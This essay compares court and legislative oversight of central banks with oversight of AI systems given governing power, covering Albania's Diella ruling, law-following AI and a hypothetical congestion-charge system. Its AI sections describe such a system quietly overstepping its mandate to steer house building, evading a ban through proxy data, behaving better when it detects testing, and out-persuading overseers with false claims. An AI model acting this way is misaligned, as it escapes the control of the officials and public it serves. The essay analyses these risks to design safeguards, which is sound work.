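De Boer and van 't Klooster doubt that politicians would misuse greater influence over the ECB as critics fear. EU countries hold elections at different times, and EU decisions involve too many bodies for any one government to order a boom before its own election. They also distinguish setting next month's interest rate, where the temptation to misuse influence is strong, from deciding what kinds of bonds the ECB may buy, which concerns the economy's longer-term direction.

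Entrenchment is easiest to defend for the ECB's price stability objective and its protection from political orders, because a government that wanted inflation would attack these first. It is harder to defend for detailed rules about instruments, which go out of date as markets change.

### What judges can add

Galle and Huq think the Fed would be more independent if courts reviewed more of its decisions. They want the Fed to publish major proposals, invite comments and answer the substantial ones. A judge could then check whether the statute allows the decision and whether the Fed based it on evidence. If a president pressed the Fed to cut interest rates, its officials would need economic evidence for a cut, which they might not find.

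They also see review as a way to weaken the influence of banks. A Fed that is close to bankers will probably be tough on inflation, which suits most of the public. But on bank regulation, the interests of bankers and the public often differ. An agency that must answer everyone's comments in public finds it harder to listen only to the industry.

Galle and Huq would let people sue over the Fed's regulations, and perhaps over major policy decisions such as interest rate targets, but not over its daily transactions. They argue that standing need not be an obstacle, because some traders bet on bond prices rising and others on their falling, so almost any decision that moves prices will hurt someone directly. A trader with a known position could show a more definite loss than Henry Reuss did in 1978. But the judges in that case also objected that nearly the whole public shares such losses, and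 it is unclear whether they would treat a trader differently.

Judicial review could also increase the banking industry's influence, because banks can afford to sue and often have the most to gain. For example, groups representing banks sued over the Fed's stress tests in December 2024. Galle and Huq acknowledge the danger but think it depends on the details of administrative law.

Ostrowski describes another harm, which lawyers call policy distortion. Officials may choose a less effective measure because it is easier to defend in court, or describe a measure misleadingly so that judges will treat it leniently. Even a lawsuit the Fed wins can do damage, because investors may avoid a programme that a court might strike down.

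The case for judicial review is stronger in the European Union, because no legislature oversees the ECB as closely as Congress oversees the Fed. Letzler and Waibel therefore see review by the Court of Justice as a counterweight to the ECB's independence. They object to the German court's review in *Weiss*, which they describe as coming "through the back door". Complainants needed only the right to vote in Germany to challenge a policy made for the whole euro area. A French or Greek voter who benefited from the bond purchases had no comparable way to defend them before the German court.

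Letzler and Waibel find that *Weiss* has had limited practical consequences so far, apart from fuller explanations of proportionality in the ECB's decisions. The ruling may have contributed less to those explanations than it appears. De Boer and van 't Klooster note that Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, discussed the side effects of its policies in a speech in Karlsruhe three months before the ruling. A survey of whether the German cases raised public trust in the ECB would have to distinguish the effect of the rulings from that of the pandemic and the inflation that followed.

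### Reasons that a parliament can use

Mendes thinks judges developed the right principles for reviewing monetary policy but should not be the ones to apply them. The three principles, which the Court of Justice applied to the ECB in *Gauweiler*, are proportionality, a careful and impartial examination of the evidence, and the duty to give reasons. She would use the German court's stricter version of proportionality, which takes side effects into account.

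A court must declare a measure lawful or unlawful, so judges who cannot assess the economics tend to defer, and their approval may then discourage political debate. A member of parliament can accept that a bond programme is lawful and still say that it was a bad choice. The duty to give reasons suits parliamentary scrutiny because it first appeared in the European treaties of the 1950s partly to help the public understand and investigate powerful officials. The Court of Justice later narrowed it mostly to what litigants and judges need.

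The European Parliament could apply these principles when its economic committee questions the ECB's president. The committee does this four times a year, although the treaty requires little more than an annual report. A 2009 study found these exchanges superficial and unfocused, and later studies reached similar conclusions. Under Mendes's proposal, members would ask which alternatives the ECB had considered, whom each would have helped or hurt, and what evidence it had used. She argues that this is compatible with the ECB's independence because members would judge past decisions without giving instructions.

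Parliament could start without a treaty change, but it could not punish a poor answer. Mendes admits that members may prefer to avoid responsibility for monetary policy, as governments have. Her proposal could reduce the pressure on judges, who could more easily justify a light review if parliamentarians were doing a thorough one, though she does not claim that it would make the ECB democratic.

The constitutional lawyer Marijn van der Sluis (2025), in *Who needs accountability?*, questions the premise behind such proposals, since national parliaments approved the treaty that gave the ECB so much independence and so little accountability. He calls it "paternalistic" to demand more accountability in the name of democracy, because this disregards what parliaments have already decided. In his view, anyone who doubts the ECB's democratic legitimacy should first examine the legitimacy of the treaties.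 He also thinks that research on accountability neglects the ECB's unusual position of running a single monetary policy while economic policy remains much less centralised.

Van der Sluis is right that better hearings cannot repair a bad mandate. His argument is weaker for choices that nobody foresaw in 1992. When parliaments approved an independent central bank to control inflation, they did not decide whether it should buy more than €2 trillion of government bonds. They also did not forbid the European Parliament to ask harder questions, and Mendes finds no such ban in the treaty.

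### Designs that combine legislatures and courts

Several designs share the work between elected politicians, judges and the central bank. They differ most in what happens if politicians do nothing.

| Design | Does it exist? | If politicians do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Courts rule on the Fed's powers between crises so that Congress can respond | Proposal | The court's interpretation stands |
| The ECB's mandate expires every ten years | Proposal | The ECB loses its mandate |
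| New ECB instruments expire after two years | Proposal | The instrument lapses |
| The Treasury defines price stability every year | Yes, in the United Kingdom | The Treasury breaks the law |
| The Treasury can override the central bank in extreme circumstances | Yes, in the United Kingdom, with no sign of any use | The bank's decision stands |
| The Fed publishes its interpretations of its own powers | Proposal; the Fed has released short excerpts | The Fed's interpretation stands |

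### Courts that prompt Congress to decide

Ostrowski accepts that judges should stay out during a crisis, but wants them to examine the Fed's powers afterwards. If a plaintiff had sued on the day of AIG's rescue in September 2008 and asked for an immediate order to stop it, Ostrowski would have wanted the court to refuse, because the order might have destabilised the whole financial system. The court would have heard the rest of the case later. If it found the lending unlawful, it could forbid new loans of that kind while leaving existing ones in place.

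The Fed would learn before the next crisis that it lacked a power, and would have a reason to ask Congress for it. At present it has little reason to ask, because courts rarely rule. Congress could also consider the request in calmer conditions than in December 2020, when it debated limits on emergency lending for only a few days while negotiating a much larger relief bill. Litigation is often slow enough that rulings come after the crisis has passed. The two main AIG lawsuits began in November 2011, and the appeals courts decided them in 2014 and 2017.

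Ostrowski would give the Fed more freedom on matters close to its expertise. She thinks it could include climate disasters in its stress tests, but should face closer scrutiny if it made emergency support depend on a company's carbon emissions. Courts have drawn similar lines in disputes over bank mergers. In 1962 one appeals court upheld the Fed's refusal to approve a merger that the Fed thought would concentrate banking too much in Minnesota. Another ruled against a refusal based on the share price, because the Fed's argument implied no limit on its power to refuse.

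The plan fails if nobody has standing to sue or if Congress ignores the ruling. The closest real example is the European dispute over clearing houses, in which the General Court ruled that the ECB lacked a power, and the ECB requested that power but later withdrew the request. A similar outcome in the United States could be dangerous if the court had misread the statute, because 41 senators could stop Congress from restoring a power the Fed needed in the next crisis.

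### Mandates that expire

Dezernat Zukunft wants to add a sunset clause to the ECB's mandate. At present, a government that benefits from an outdated mandate can keep it by refusing to agree to a change. If the mandate expired every ten years, that government would have to accept a new one or have none.

The think tank also proposes that politicians review the ECB's instruments every five years. The ECB could still introduce new ones in a crisis, but they would lapse after two years unless ratified. A new parliament for the euro area, elected or chosen by lottery, would carry out these reviews and appoint the Governing Council. All this would require a treaty change, so the governments that benefit from the present veto would have to give it up.

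The two-year limit would have worked faster than the courts did. Politicians would have had to approve Outright Monetary Transactions by September 2014, nine months before the Court of Justice ruled in *Gauweiler*. Counting from the first purchases, they would have had to approve the public sector programme by March 2017, four months before the German judges referred *Weiss* to the Court of Justice. But Outright Monetary Transactions calmed investors because the ECB promised purchases without a limit, and that promise might have been less convincing with an expiry date.

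The ten-year limit on the mandate is riskier. Congress gave the First and Second Banks of the United States twenty-year charters, which expired in 1811 and 1836 because politicians could not agree to renew them. Congress also gave the Federal Reserve Banks twenty-year charters at first, but removed the limit in 1927.

Any ten-year bond would be outstanding on at least one renewal date, so lenders would have to consider what might happen then. The governments that needed the ECB least could also demand concessions as the deadline approached. Letting the old mandate continue until governments agreed on a new one would remove the risk of having no mandate, but it would restore the veto that Dezernat Zukunft wants to abolish.

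### The British override

In the United Kingdom, section 12 of the Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to state at least once a year what price stability means and what the government's economic policy is. The Bank then sets interest rates to meet the Treasury's target. De Boer and van 't Klooster suggest a similar procedure for the EU, in which the Council and the European Parliament would regularly specify the inflation target and explain how the ECB should interpret its secondary objective.

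British governments could have raised the inflation target every year, but they have changed the figure only once, in 2003, when they replaced a target of 2.5 per cent with one of 2 per cent on a different price index. This record does not support the fear that politicians would keep loosening the target.

Under the override in section 19, the Treasury may by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must consult the Bank's governor first and put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case.

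If the Treasury can openly override the Bank's decision and chooses not to, voters can reasonably hold it responsible for letting the decision stand. But the override deals with policy that the government considers harmful, and the courts still decide whether the Bank has exceeded its legal powers.

An override can do harm if a government uses it too freely. Van der Sluis cites a warning from Fabian Amtenbrink, a legal scholar who has studied central bank accountability, that a bank cannot pursue sound policy if politicians may override it "on any grounds". The British conditions reduce this danger, but the Treasury is the first to judge what counts as extreme. A minister could also threaten an override in private and get a lower interest rate without issuing an order for Parliament to vote on.

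Galle and Huq describe a related risk in the United States. If the Treasury could overrule the Fed on financial regulation, it might approve a regulation the Fed wanted in return for the interest rate the President wanted. The EU would have to revise its treaties to adopt a British-style override of the ECB, because they bar governments from giving it instructions. The euro area also has no single finance ministry to issue such an order.

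### Published legal interpretations

The 2021 article *Towards an Administrative Law of Central Banking*, by the law professors Peter Conti-Brown, Yair Listokin and Nicholas Parrillo, proposes a more modest reform in which the Fed would be more open about how it interprets the law and makes major policies. The Fed could, for example, publish its view of which borrowers section 13(3) covers and invite comments before a crisis. Members of Congress who disagreed could then try to change the law, and outsiders would notice if the Fed later departed from its published view.

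Clear statements may also make some rescues unnecessary. Ostrowski quotes the article's argument that firms will take fewer risks if they believe the central bank will not save them. The Fed could begin publishing its interpretations without new legislation, but so far the public has seen only the excerpts from the "Doomsday Book".

The Fed might publish a statement of its powers so vague that it excluded nothing. A precise statement is also risky, because if the Fed announced that it could not lend to a certain kind of firm, investors might pull their money out of those firms at the first sign of trouble. And a central bank that interprets its own powers has an obvious interest in reading them broadly.

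Galle and Huq report that the article omits judicial review, partly because few people would have standing to sue and partly because officials care about their reputations. They would add review because they doubt that an agency will take comments seriously if no outsider can check its response. Ostrowski also doubts that the Fed will define the limits of its authority without some judicial check. A published interpretation would give judges something definite to review before the next crisis, provided that someone it had already harmed brought a suit.

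## Setting and enforcing limits on AI systems that govern

Arrangements for policing a central bank are based on the assumption that its officials are people, who work at a human pace and keep the same job for years. An AI system with governing authority would not fit that assumption. However, no government is known to have given an AI system anything close to a central bank's power, and the system that has attracted the most attention has very little power.

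### What AI systems may decide in 2026

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella, which was already answering questions on the government's online services portal. Newsday reported his promise that, with Diella's help, "public tenders will be 100% free of corruption". Two presidential decrees that month made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

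Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages, arguing that the President had invented a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution or any statute. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the court's statement, in which the judges hold that the use of a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace public powers.

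The judges took this position without hearing the merits. They found that the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would legislation. They also found that the members of parliament lacked standing to raise a dispute over powers, because the decrees had taken no power from them. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges said that the rules on who may serve as a minister do not apply to Diella because it is a program and not a person. The decrees therefore remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026).

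The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court described Diella as an aid for processing data in public procurement, and held that responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the official who legally holds the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists conditions that the judges attached to public uses of AI, including a clear and foreseeable legal basis, human supervision, safeguards against bias, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. It is uncertain how far these conditions bind the government, because the judges declined to decide the case on the merits.

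One judge agreed with the result but thought the court had gone beyond what the plaintiffs asked, which might stop others from raising the same questions later. Two dissenters, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have heard the case on its merits. They argued that a minister has to carry political and legal responsibility, which only a human being can do.

The majority seems to be right about what Diella does. DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and quoted an information technology specialist who called it "just a chatbot". But the ruling leaves a gap where an official signs every tender award that a system recommends. The system then in effect makes the decisions, though the official remains formally responsible, and a court that looks only at the legal form will find nothing to review.

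Ordinary automated decisions have more legal force than Diella but get much less publicity. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets a machine issue an administrative decision with no official involved, but only where another law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal effects on them, though national law can make exceptions if it protects their interests in other ways.

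Systems with no discretion can still do great damage. From 2015 an Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back from anyone whose welfare payments then looked too high. This simple calculation was wrong for many people with irregular work. In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, Australia's Federal Court declared one of these debts invalid, with the government's consent. A judge of the same court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

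A central bank has discretion that German law does not allow a machine to exercise, and the government usually may not overrule the bank's decisions. If legislators ever gave an AI system both that discretion and that independence, they would have to write its mandate and decide who enforces it.

### Writing a mandate that a machine can follow

American law might be less of an obstacle to governing with AI than people expect. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that federal agencies can use machine learning within existing doctrine. The Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power. A learning algorithm should meet this requirement easily, because people must choose its goal and state it mathematically.

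The trouble is that legislators often leave out part of the goal, as Congress did by not ranking the Fed's goals for prices and employment. An AI system with the same mandate might minimise a formula such as

loss = (inflation − 2)² + *w* × (unemployment − 4)²,

in which 4 per cent stands for full employment and *w* is the weight on unemployment. Suppose one policy would lead to 3 per cent inflation and 6 per cent unemployment, and another to 4 per cent inflation and 4.5 per cent unemployment. If *w* is 0.5, the losses are 3 and about 4.1, so the system picks lower inflation. If *w* is 1, the losses are 5 and about 4.3, and it picks lower unemployment. Whoever types in the weight decides a question that Congress left open. Fed officials already make this choice, but they make it meeting by meeting and have to defend it in testimony. An engineer could make it once, in a settings file.

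More careful drafting would help only up to a point, because nobody can specify how an AI system should serve its principal's aims in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goal that designers give a system to a contract, which also can't cover every situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same comparison for language models.

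People manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and a sense of what others would find outrageous fill the gaps. Central bankers do this too, as Alan Greenspan's caution over an inflation target in 1996 showed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. Until someone does, a gap in a governing AI system's mandate is more dangerous than the same gap in a central bank's statute, because the system may treat whatever the text leaves out as permitted.

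Legal scholars have written a good deal about whether AI systems should obey the law, but no published study seems to compare legislatures and courts as enforcers of an AI system's mandate. The comparison has to be inferred from the central bank cases, and the inference is least reliable where central banks and AI systems differ most.

### Decisions faster than any case or bill

A system that resets a road charge every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. It would make about 79,000 in the nine months that Congress took to close the Fed's pandemic lending programmes, and about 289,000 in the 33 months between the European Central Bank's announcement of Outright Monetary Transactions and the *Gauweiler* judgment.

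An AI system's speed or scale can make old rules inadequate even if the system follows them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that conduct that is harmless in a person may do harm at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of trading systems might learn to get around rules that regulators wrote to stop people from manipulating markets.

The speed of the system's decisions is less of a problem if judges or legislators review its method for calculating charges rather than each charge. In *Raichle*, Judge Hand objected that the trouble in a money market would be over before a court could diagnose it. That objection applies even more strongly to a charge that lasts five minutes, but it does not apply to the method, which may stay the same for months.

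Even so, when speed matters, the legislature normally has the advantage because it can write rules beforehand. Courts usually wait until someone has suffered harm and sued. They can issue an interim order while a case continues, but a judge needs to know what should replace the system in the meantime. A central bank in a panic often has no safe replacement, but many AI systems would have one if the legislature had required the old procedure to be kept ready.

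### Harms that everyone shares

Robodebt took a long time to correct, but its victims could easily show an injury because each had a letter demanding money. A system that sets one charge or one interest rate for everybody is harder to challenge. American judges dismissed Henry Reuss's suit over monetary policy partly because nearly the whole public shared his complaint, and they could reject a resident's challenge to a citywide algorithm for the same reason.

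In Albania, members of parliament lacked standing to ask whether a machine may act as a minister, but the actor Anila Bisha was able to sue over the use of her face and voice for Diella, the government's AI "minister". *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that her contract allowed the government to use them for a digital assistant, and that she wanted the court to suspend Diella until it gave a final ruling. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) also describes the suit as a matter of consent. Bisha's injury is personal, as Lisa Cook's was when the President tried to dismiss her from the Federal Reserve Board. But even if Bisha wins everything she asked for, the government can keep Diella as minister by giving it another face.

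Legislatures are therefore better placed than courts to respond when a policy affects everyone, because their members can act on a complaint that everybody shares. The size of this advantage depends on the law, since legislators can also decide who may sue. A statute on governing AI could let residents, or a public auditor with its own lawyers, sue without showing a personal loss, much as German voters could over the ECB's bond purchases. American federal courts would probably still require a concrete injury, so an auditor who can order a suspension without going to court might be more useful in the United States.

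### The same text with a different system behind it

A Federal Reserve governor serves for up to 14 years, and a new one joins six colleagues who remember what the Board did before. A developer, by contrast, can replace the model behind an AI system overnight and keep its name and legal mandate. Retraining can also change the system's behaviour, even if the engineers only meant to improve its forecasts.

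This weakens control by both courts and legislatures. A ruling that one version of a system keeps within its mandate settles what the mandate means, but it does not show how the next version will behave. It is already doubtful whether Congress consented to the Fed's bond purchases by doing nothing about them. Its silence about a retrained AI system would be even weaker evidence of consent, because members may not know that the system has changed.

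A rule that ties legal authority to a tested version would work better than either body's general oversight. The legislature would authorise a particular version, and a substantial change would end the authorisation until someone had checked the new one. The difficult part is defining "substantial". Engineers may adjust a system every week, and if each adjustment needed a vote, members would soon approve them all without reading them. A test that measures how much the system's decisions have changed seems more practical than a definition based on how the engineers changed it.

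### Limits that engineers can build in and test

An AI system, unlike a central banker, can be built so that it cannot exceed certain limits. For example, an engineer can place a small separate program between the system and the public that rejects any charge above a ceiling. Such a check is simple enough for a legislator to understand and an auditor to verify, but it works only for limits that someone can express in numbers or lists. A ban on making economic policy is hard to program, as the disputes in *Pringle* and *Weiss* over what counts as economic policy illustrate.

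An AI system would have to understand any limits that need interpretation. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should refuse unlawful instructions by design. Older legal scholarship assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current systems can read statutes in ordinary language with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues think a broad duty to obey the law is now a realistic goal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cautiously calls the same idea a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

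The proposal for law-following AI rests mainly on an argument about deterrence. A human official who breaks the law may face prosecution, a civil suit or dismissal, but none of these deters an AI agent. An agent loyal only to its principal will obey the law only when breaking it would get the principal into trouble, and legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from such trouble. A court order to the principal adds little deterrence, because the agent may find an unlawful method that nobody can trace. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, emphasises that it builds on the ordinary law of agency, which has always assumed that agents have their own duty to follow the law, whatever their principals want.

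If punishment does not deter, the checking has to come earlier. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want proof that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before a government entrusts it with power. A legislature, or a regulator it sets up, is better suited to this than a court, because courts rarely rule on something that has not happened yet. Legislators could also test a system on thousands of invented crises and see what it did, which no parliament could do with the ECB before approving its mandate.

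OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran such a check on a general-purpose model in 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The episode is encouraging because the test found the problem before the public got access to the model. However, OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided how to respond. A company that needed the revenue more, or feared a competitor more, might have decided differently.

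Limits that a developer sets for itself can also change. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy that governs how it handles increasingly capable systems. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. But Anthropic was able to amend a limit on itself when keeping it threatened to put the company at a disadvantage.

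Central banks have a mild version of the same freedom, because the Fed and the ECB each chose their own definition of price stability. Neither could have abolished the goal itself. For a governing AI system, the equivalent rule is that neither the developer nor the agency running the system may change the built-in limits or the tests.

Even a strict outside tester will miss some failures. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, so they have the same gaps as the mandate, and a capable system might behave better when it can tell it is being tested. A court that hears complaints afterwards is the natural place to address failures that nobody foresaw.

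### A system that can argue for itself

When German judges ruled against the ECB's bond purchases in 2020, they asked for a better explanation, and the Bundestag accepted the one it received. In much of the oversight that scholars recommend for central banks, officials likewise give reasons and politicians or judges weigh them. Such oversight depends on the overseers being able to tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good.

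*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some cause for doubt. Three of its four experiments, with about 16,000 conversations, compared AI systems with human persuaders on British policy questions. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

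The likely reason is volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied.

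Hackenburg and his colleagues tested online volunteers, not judges or legislators, and an auditor who expects lobbying may resist it better. But they list the people who audit AI systems among those whom a misaligned system could influence. When they asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. A vote taken the day after a briefing is therefore more at risk than one taken months later.

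Courts have better procedures for this than legislatures do. They limit the length of written arguments, set deadlines for replies and let the other side answer. These rules resemble the restriction that removed the AI's advantage. A legislator can receive briefings of any length at any hour with nobody present to disagree. But an AI system needs to convince only a handful of judges, whereas a parliament has hundreds of members with different interests. The easiest protection would suit both courts and legislatures. A governing AI system could answer its overseers in short written replies at fixed times, and independent testers could check its factual claims before anyone relied on them.

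Overseers would also do better to test a system than to ask it to explain its decisions. A language model can write a fluent justification for nearly any decision, but the justification may not describe what produced the decision.

### A congestion charge that steers house building

A hypothetical example shows how these differences interact. A city council passes a law that gives an AI system one job, which is to reduce traffic delay by setting the charges for driving into the centre. The system updates the charges every five minutes. The engineers translate the law into a seemingly harmless instruction to minimise total delay over the next ten years.

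Two main roads lead into the city, one from the east and one from the west. Current traffic would justify a charge of €6 on each. During a routine retraining, the engineers add data on planning applications to improve the forecasts, and the system can now predict where people will live. A new home in the east, which has no railway, adds 0.8 car trips a day into the centre, while one in the west adds 0.2. Every 1,000 homes that developers build in the west instead of the east therefore means 600 fewer car trips a day.

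The system raises the eastern charge to €9 and cuts the western one to €3. Traffic this year is slightly worse than it would be with equal charges, but total delay over ten years is lower because buyers start to avoid the east and developers follow them. The system is in effect planning the city, which nobody told it to do. Someone who drives in from the east 220 days a year pays €660 more than before, and someone who drives in from the west as often pays €660 less.

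Whether this breaks the mandate is the question that divided the courts over the ECB. Under the objectives test in *Pringle*, the system is within its powers because its objective is still to reduce delay. But elected councillors normally decide where a city should build, with public hearings. Effects alone cannot settle the question, since any congestion charge has some effect on where people want to live. A sensible rule would distinguish effects the system merely causes from effects it relies on to reach its goal.

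Testers can look for that line directly in an AI system by running the same model again with future house building held fixed at its present pattern. If the eastern charge drops back to €6, the model added the other €3 only because of the effect on housing. This test isn't possible for a central bank, because nobody could rerun the ECB's Governing Council with government borrowing costs held constant.

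### With a statute and nothing else

Suppose that only the council can police the system and no court will hear a complaint. The council's great strength is that it can fix mistakes. It can change the charges, the goal or the data by a simple majority, and if it forbids something useful, it can reverse the decision.

Its weakness is that members have to notice the steering, agree that it is a problem and find time to act. Congress closed the Fed's pandemic lending programmes nine months after they began, and by then the Treasury had declined to extend most of them. In nine months developers can buy land and start to build, and a later law will not undo that. Councillors from the west may also like the new charges, and in the veto-player model a charge that is too high for the east can survive as long as one member whose agreement is necessary prefers it.

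A private interest may also capture the council's majority. Suppose companies that own land in the west paid for the majority's election campaigns. Instead of stopping the system from steering house building, the majority adds "balanced urban growth" to the system's goals. This makes the steering lawful without the majority having to defend a single planning decision. The public will see charges that an impartial machine appears to have calculated. Nothing in a statute-only design prevents this, because the body that should correct the overreach wants it.

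### With a charter and judges

Now suppose that a city charter, which the council cannot amend, limits the system to reducing traffic delay, and that judges decide what that limit means. The strongest argument for this design is that the captured majority cannot rewrite the goal. Someone will probably also have standing to sue, because a developer who owns land in the east has lost money in a way that most residents have not.

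If the case lasts as long as *Gauweiler* did, retraining may have replaced the version of the system before the judges by the time they rule. The judges also have to choose a test. If they look at objectives, the city wins, as the ECB did. If they ask for an explanation of the side effects, as the German court did in 2020, the city can have the system write one, which may run to hundreds of persuasive pages.

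A strict judgment would be risky too. If the judges held that no charge may influence where people choose to live, the city would have to switch the system off, because every charge does. Neither the council nor the voters could correct the ruling without changing the charter.

### With both, and a fixed tariff in reserve

A combined design would entrench only a small part of the mandate and let the council change the rest. The table shows one version. Its elements come from arrangements that central banks already have or that scholars have proposed for them, such as sunset clauses, but the combination is untested.

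| Part of the design | Rule for the congestion system | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched core | The system sets congestion charges and nothing else, never above €12, and no charge may depend on forecasts of house building | Two thirds of the council, voting once before and once after an election |
| Amendable detail | Zones, hours and the target for delay | The council by ordinary majority |
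| Expiry | Authority lapses after two years unless the council renews it, and a retrained version must pass outside tests before use | As for the core |
| Automatic suspension | If a test or a supported complaint shows a charge more than 10 per cent away from what the core allows, a fixed tariff replaces the system until a court rules, within 60 days | As for the core |

In this version the testers would probably catch the problem before anyone paid. They would run the retrained system with house building held fixed and get a charge of €6. The €9 the system had proposed is 50 per cent higher. If the testers missed the problem, the owner of the eastern land could complain, and the fixed tariff would apply while the court decided. The judges would have test results and a narrow question to answer. If the judges made a mistake about the zones or the hours, the council could correct it.

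The fixed tariff is the most important part. When this system's authority lapses or a complaint suspends it, the city goes back to charges that the council approved earlier, and drivers lose a little time. By contrast, the country lost its central bank when the charters of the First and Second Banks of the United States expired. Because suspending this system does little harm, the law can allow suspension before the dispute is settled.

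That would not be true of every governing system. A system that decided on emergency loans to banks could not stop for 60 days during a financial panic. The law could let such a system continue under a lower limit on each loan, with a human official approving larger ones. Automatic suspension would be less useful the more an AI system's authority resembled a central bank's.

Even for road charges, the design can fail in several ways. For example, the system could find a substitute for the forbidden forecasts. Lorries carrying building materials appear in ordinary traffic data, and a system that learned to recognise them could predict new housing without using planning applications. This would still be a breach, because the core bans dependence on forecasts of house building in any form, but the testers would have to think to look for it.

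Small changes could also add up. If the testers compare each version only with the one before it, six versions that each raise the eastern charge by 9 per cent, just under the threshold, would take it from €6 to about €10. The test has to compare each version with a fixed baseline, which the council would need to update now and then as traffic changes.

Complainants can also abuse suspension. The eastern developer gains whenever the fixed tariff is lower than the system's charge, so it has a reason to complain every few months whether or not anything is wrong. The law could allow only one suspension per version of the system unless the complainant brings new evidence. This limit would sometimes protect a system that was breaking the rules.

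The captured council remains the hardest case. It cannot put housing into the core without two thirds of the votes on both sides of an election, but it can still redraw the zones so that the eastern road falls in the most expensive one, then set a very demanding target for delay there. The system would then charge €9 again, exactly as the amended detail requires. A judge could strike this down only by finding that the council's real purpose was to steer house building. That would again mean weighing objectives and effects without a clean test, because nobody can know how the council would have voted without the campaign donations.

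The design would fail if the majority controlled more than the council. An opinion piece on Diella in European Western Balkans (2025) argued that Albania had come to resemble a single-party state, with nearly all its institutions captured, and that AI oversight of tenders therefore deserved scepticism. If the majority there also chose the testers and the judges, an entrenched core would not constrain it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naïve to assume that the legal order will adapt to very capable AI by itself, and the assumption seems even more naïve when the same people appoint all of that order's guardians.

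The law-following systems that O'Keefe and his co-authors propose would offer only partial protection here. Such a system should refuse an unlawful order from the mayor, but if the council changes the law to make the order lawful, the system should carry it out. They also want AI agents to obey core parts of constitutional law, so an agent might refuse to apply an amendment that violated the city's charter. But the agent would then be putting its own interpretation of the charter above the elected council's decision, and so setting the limits of its own mandate.
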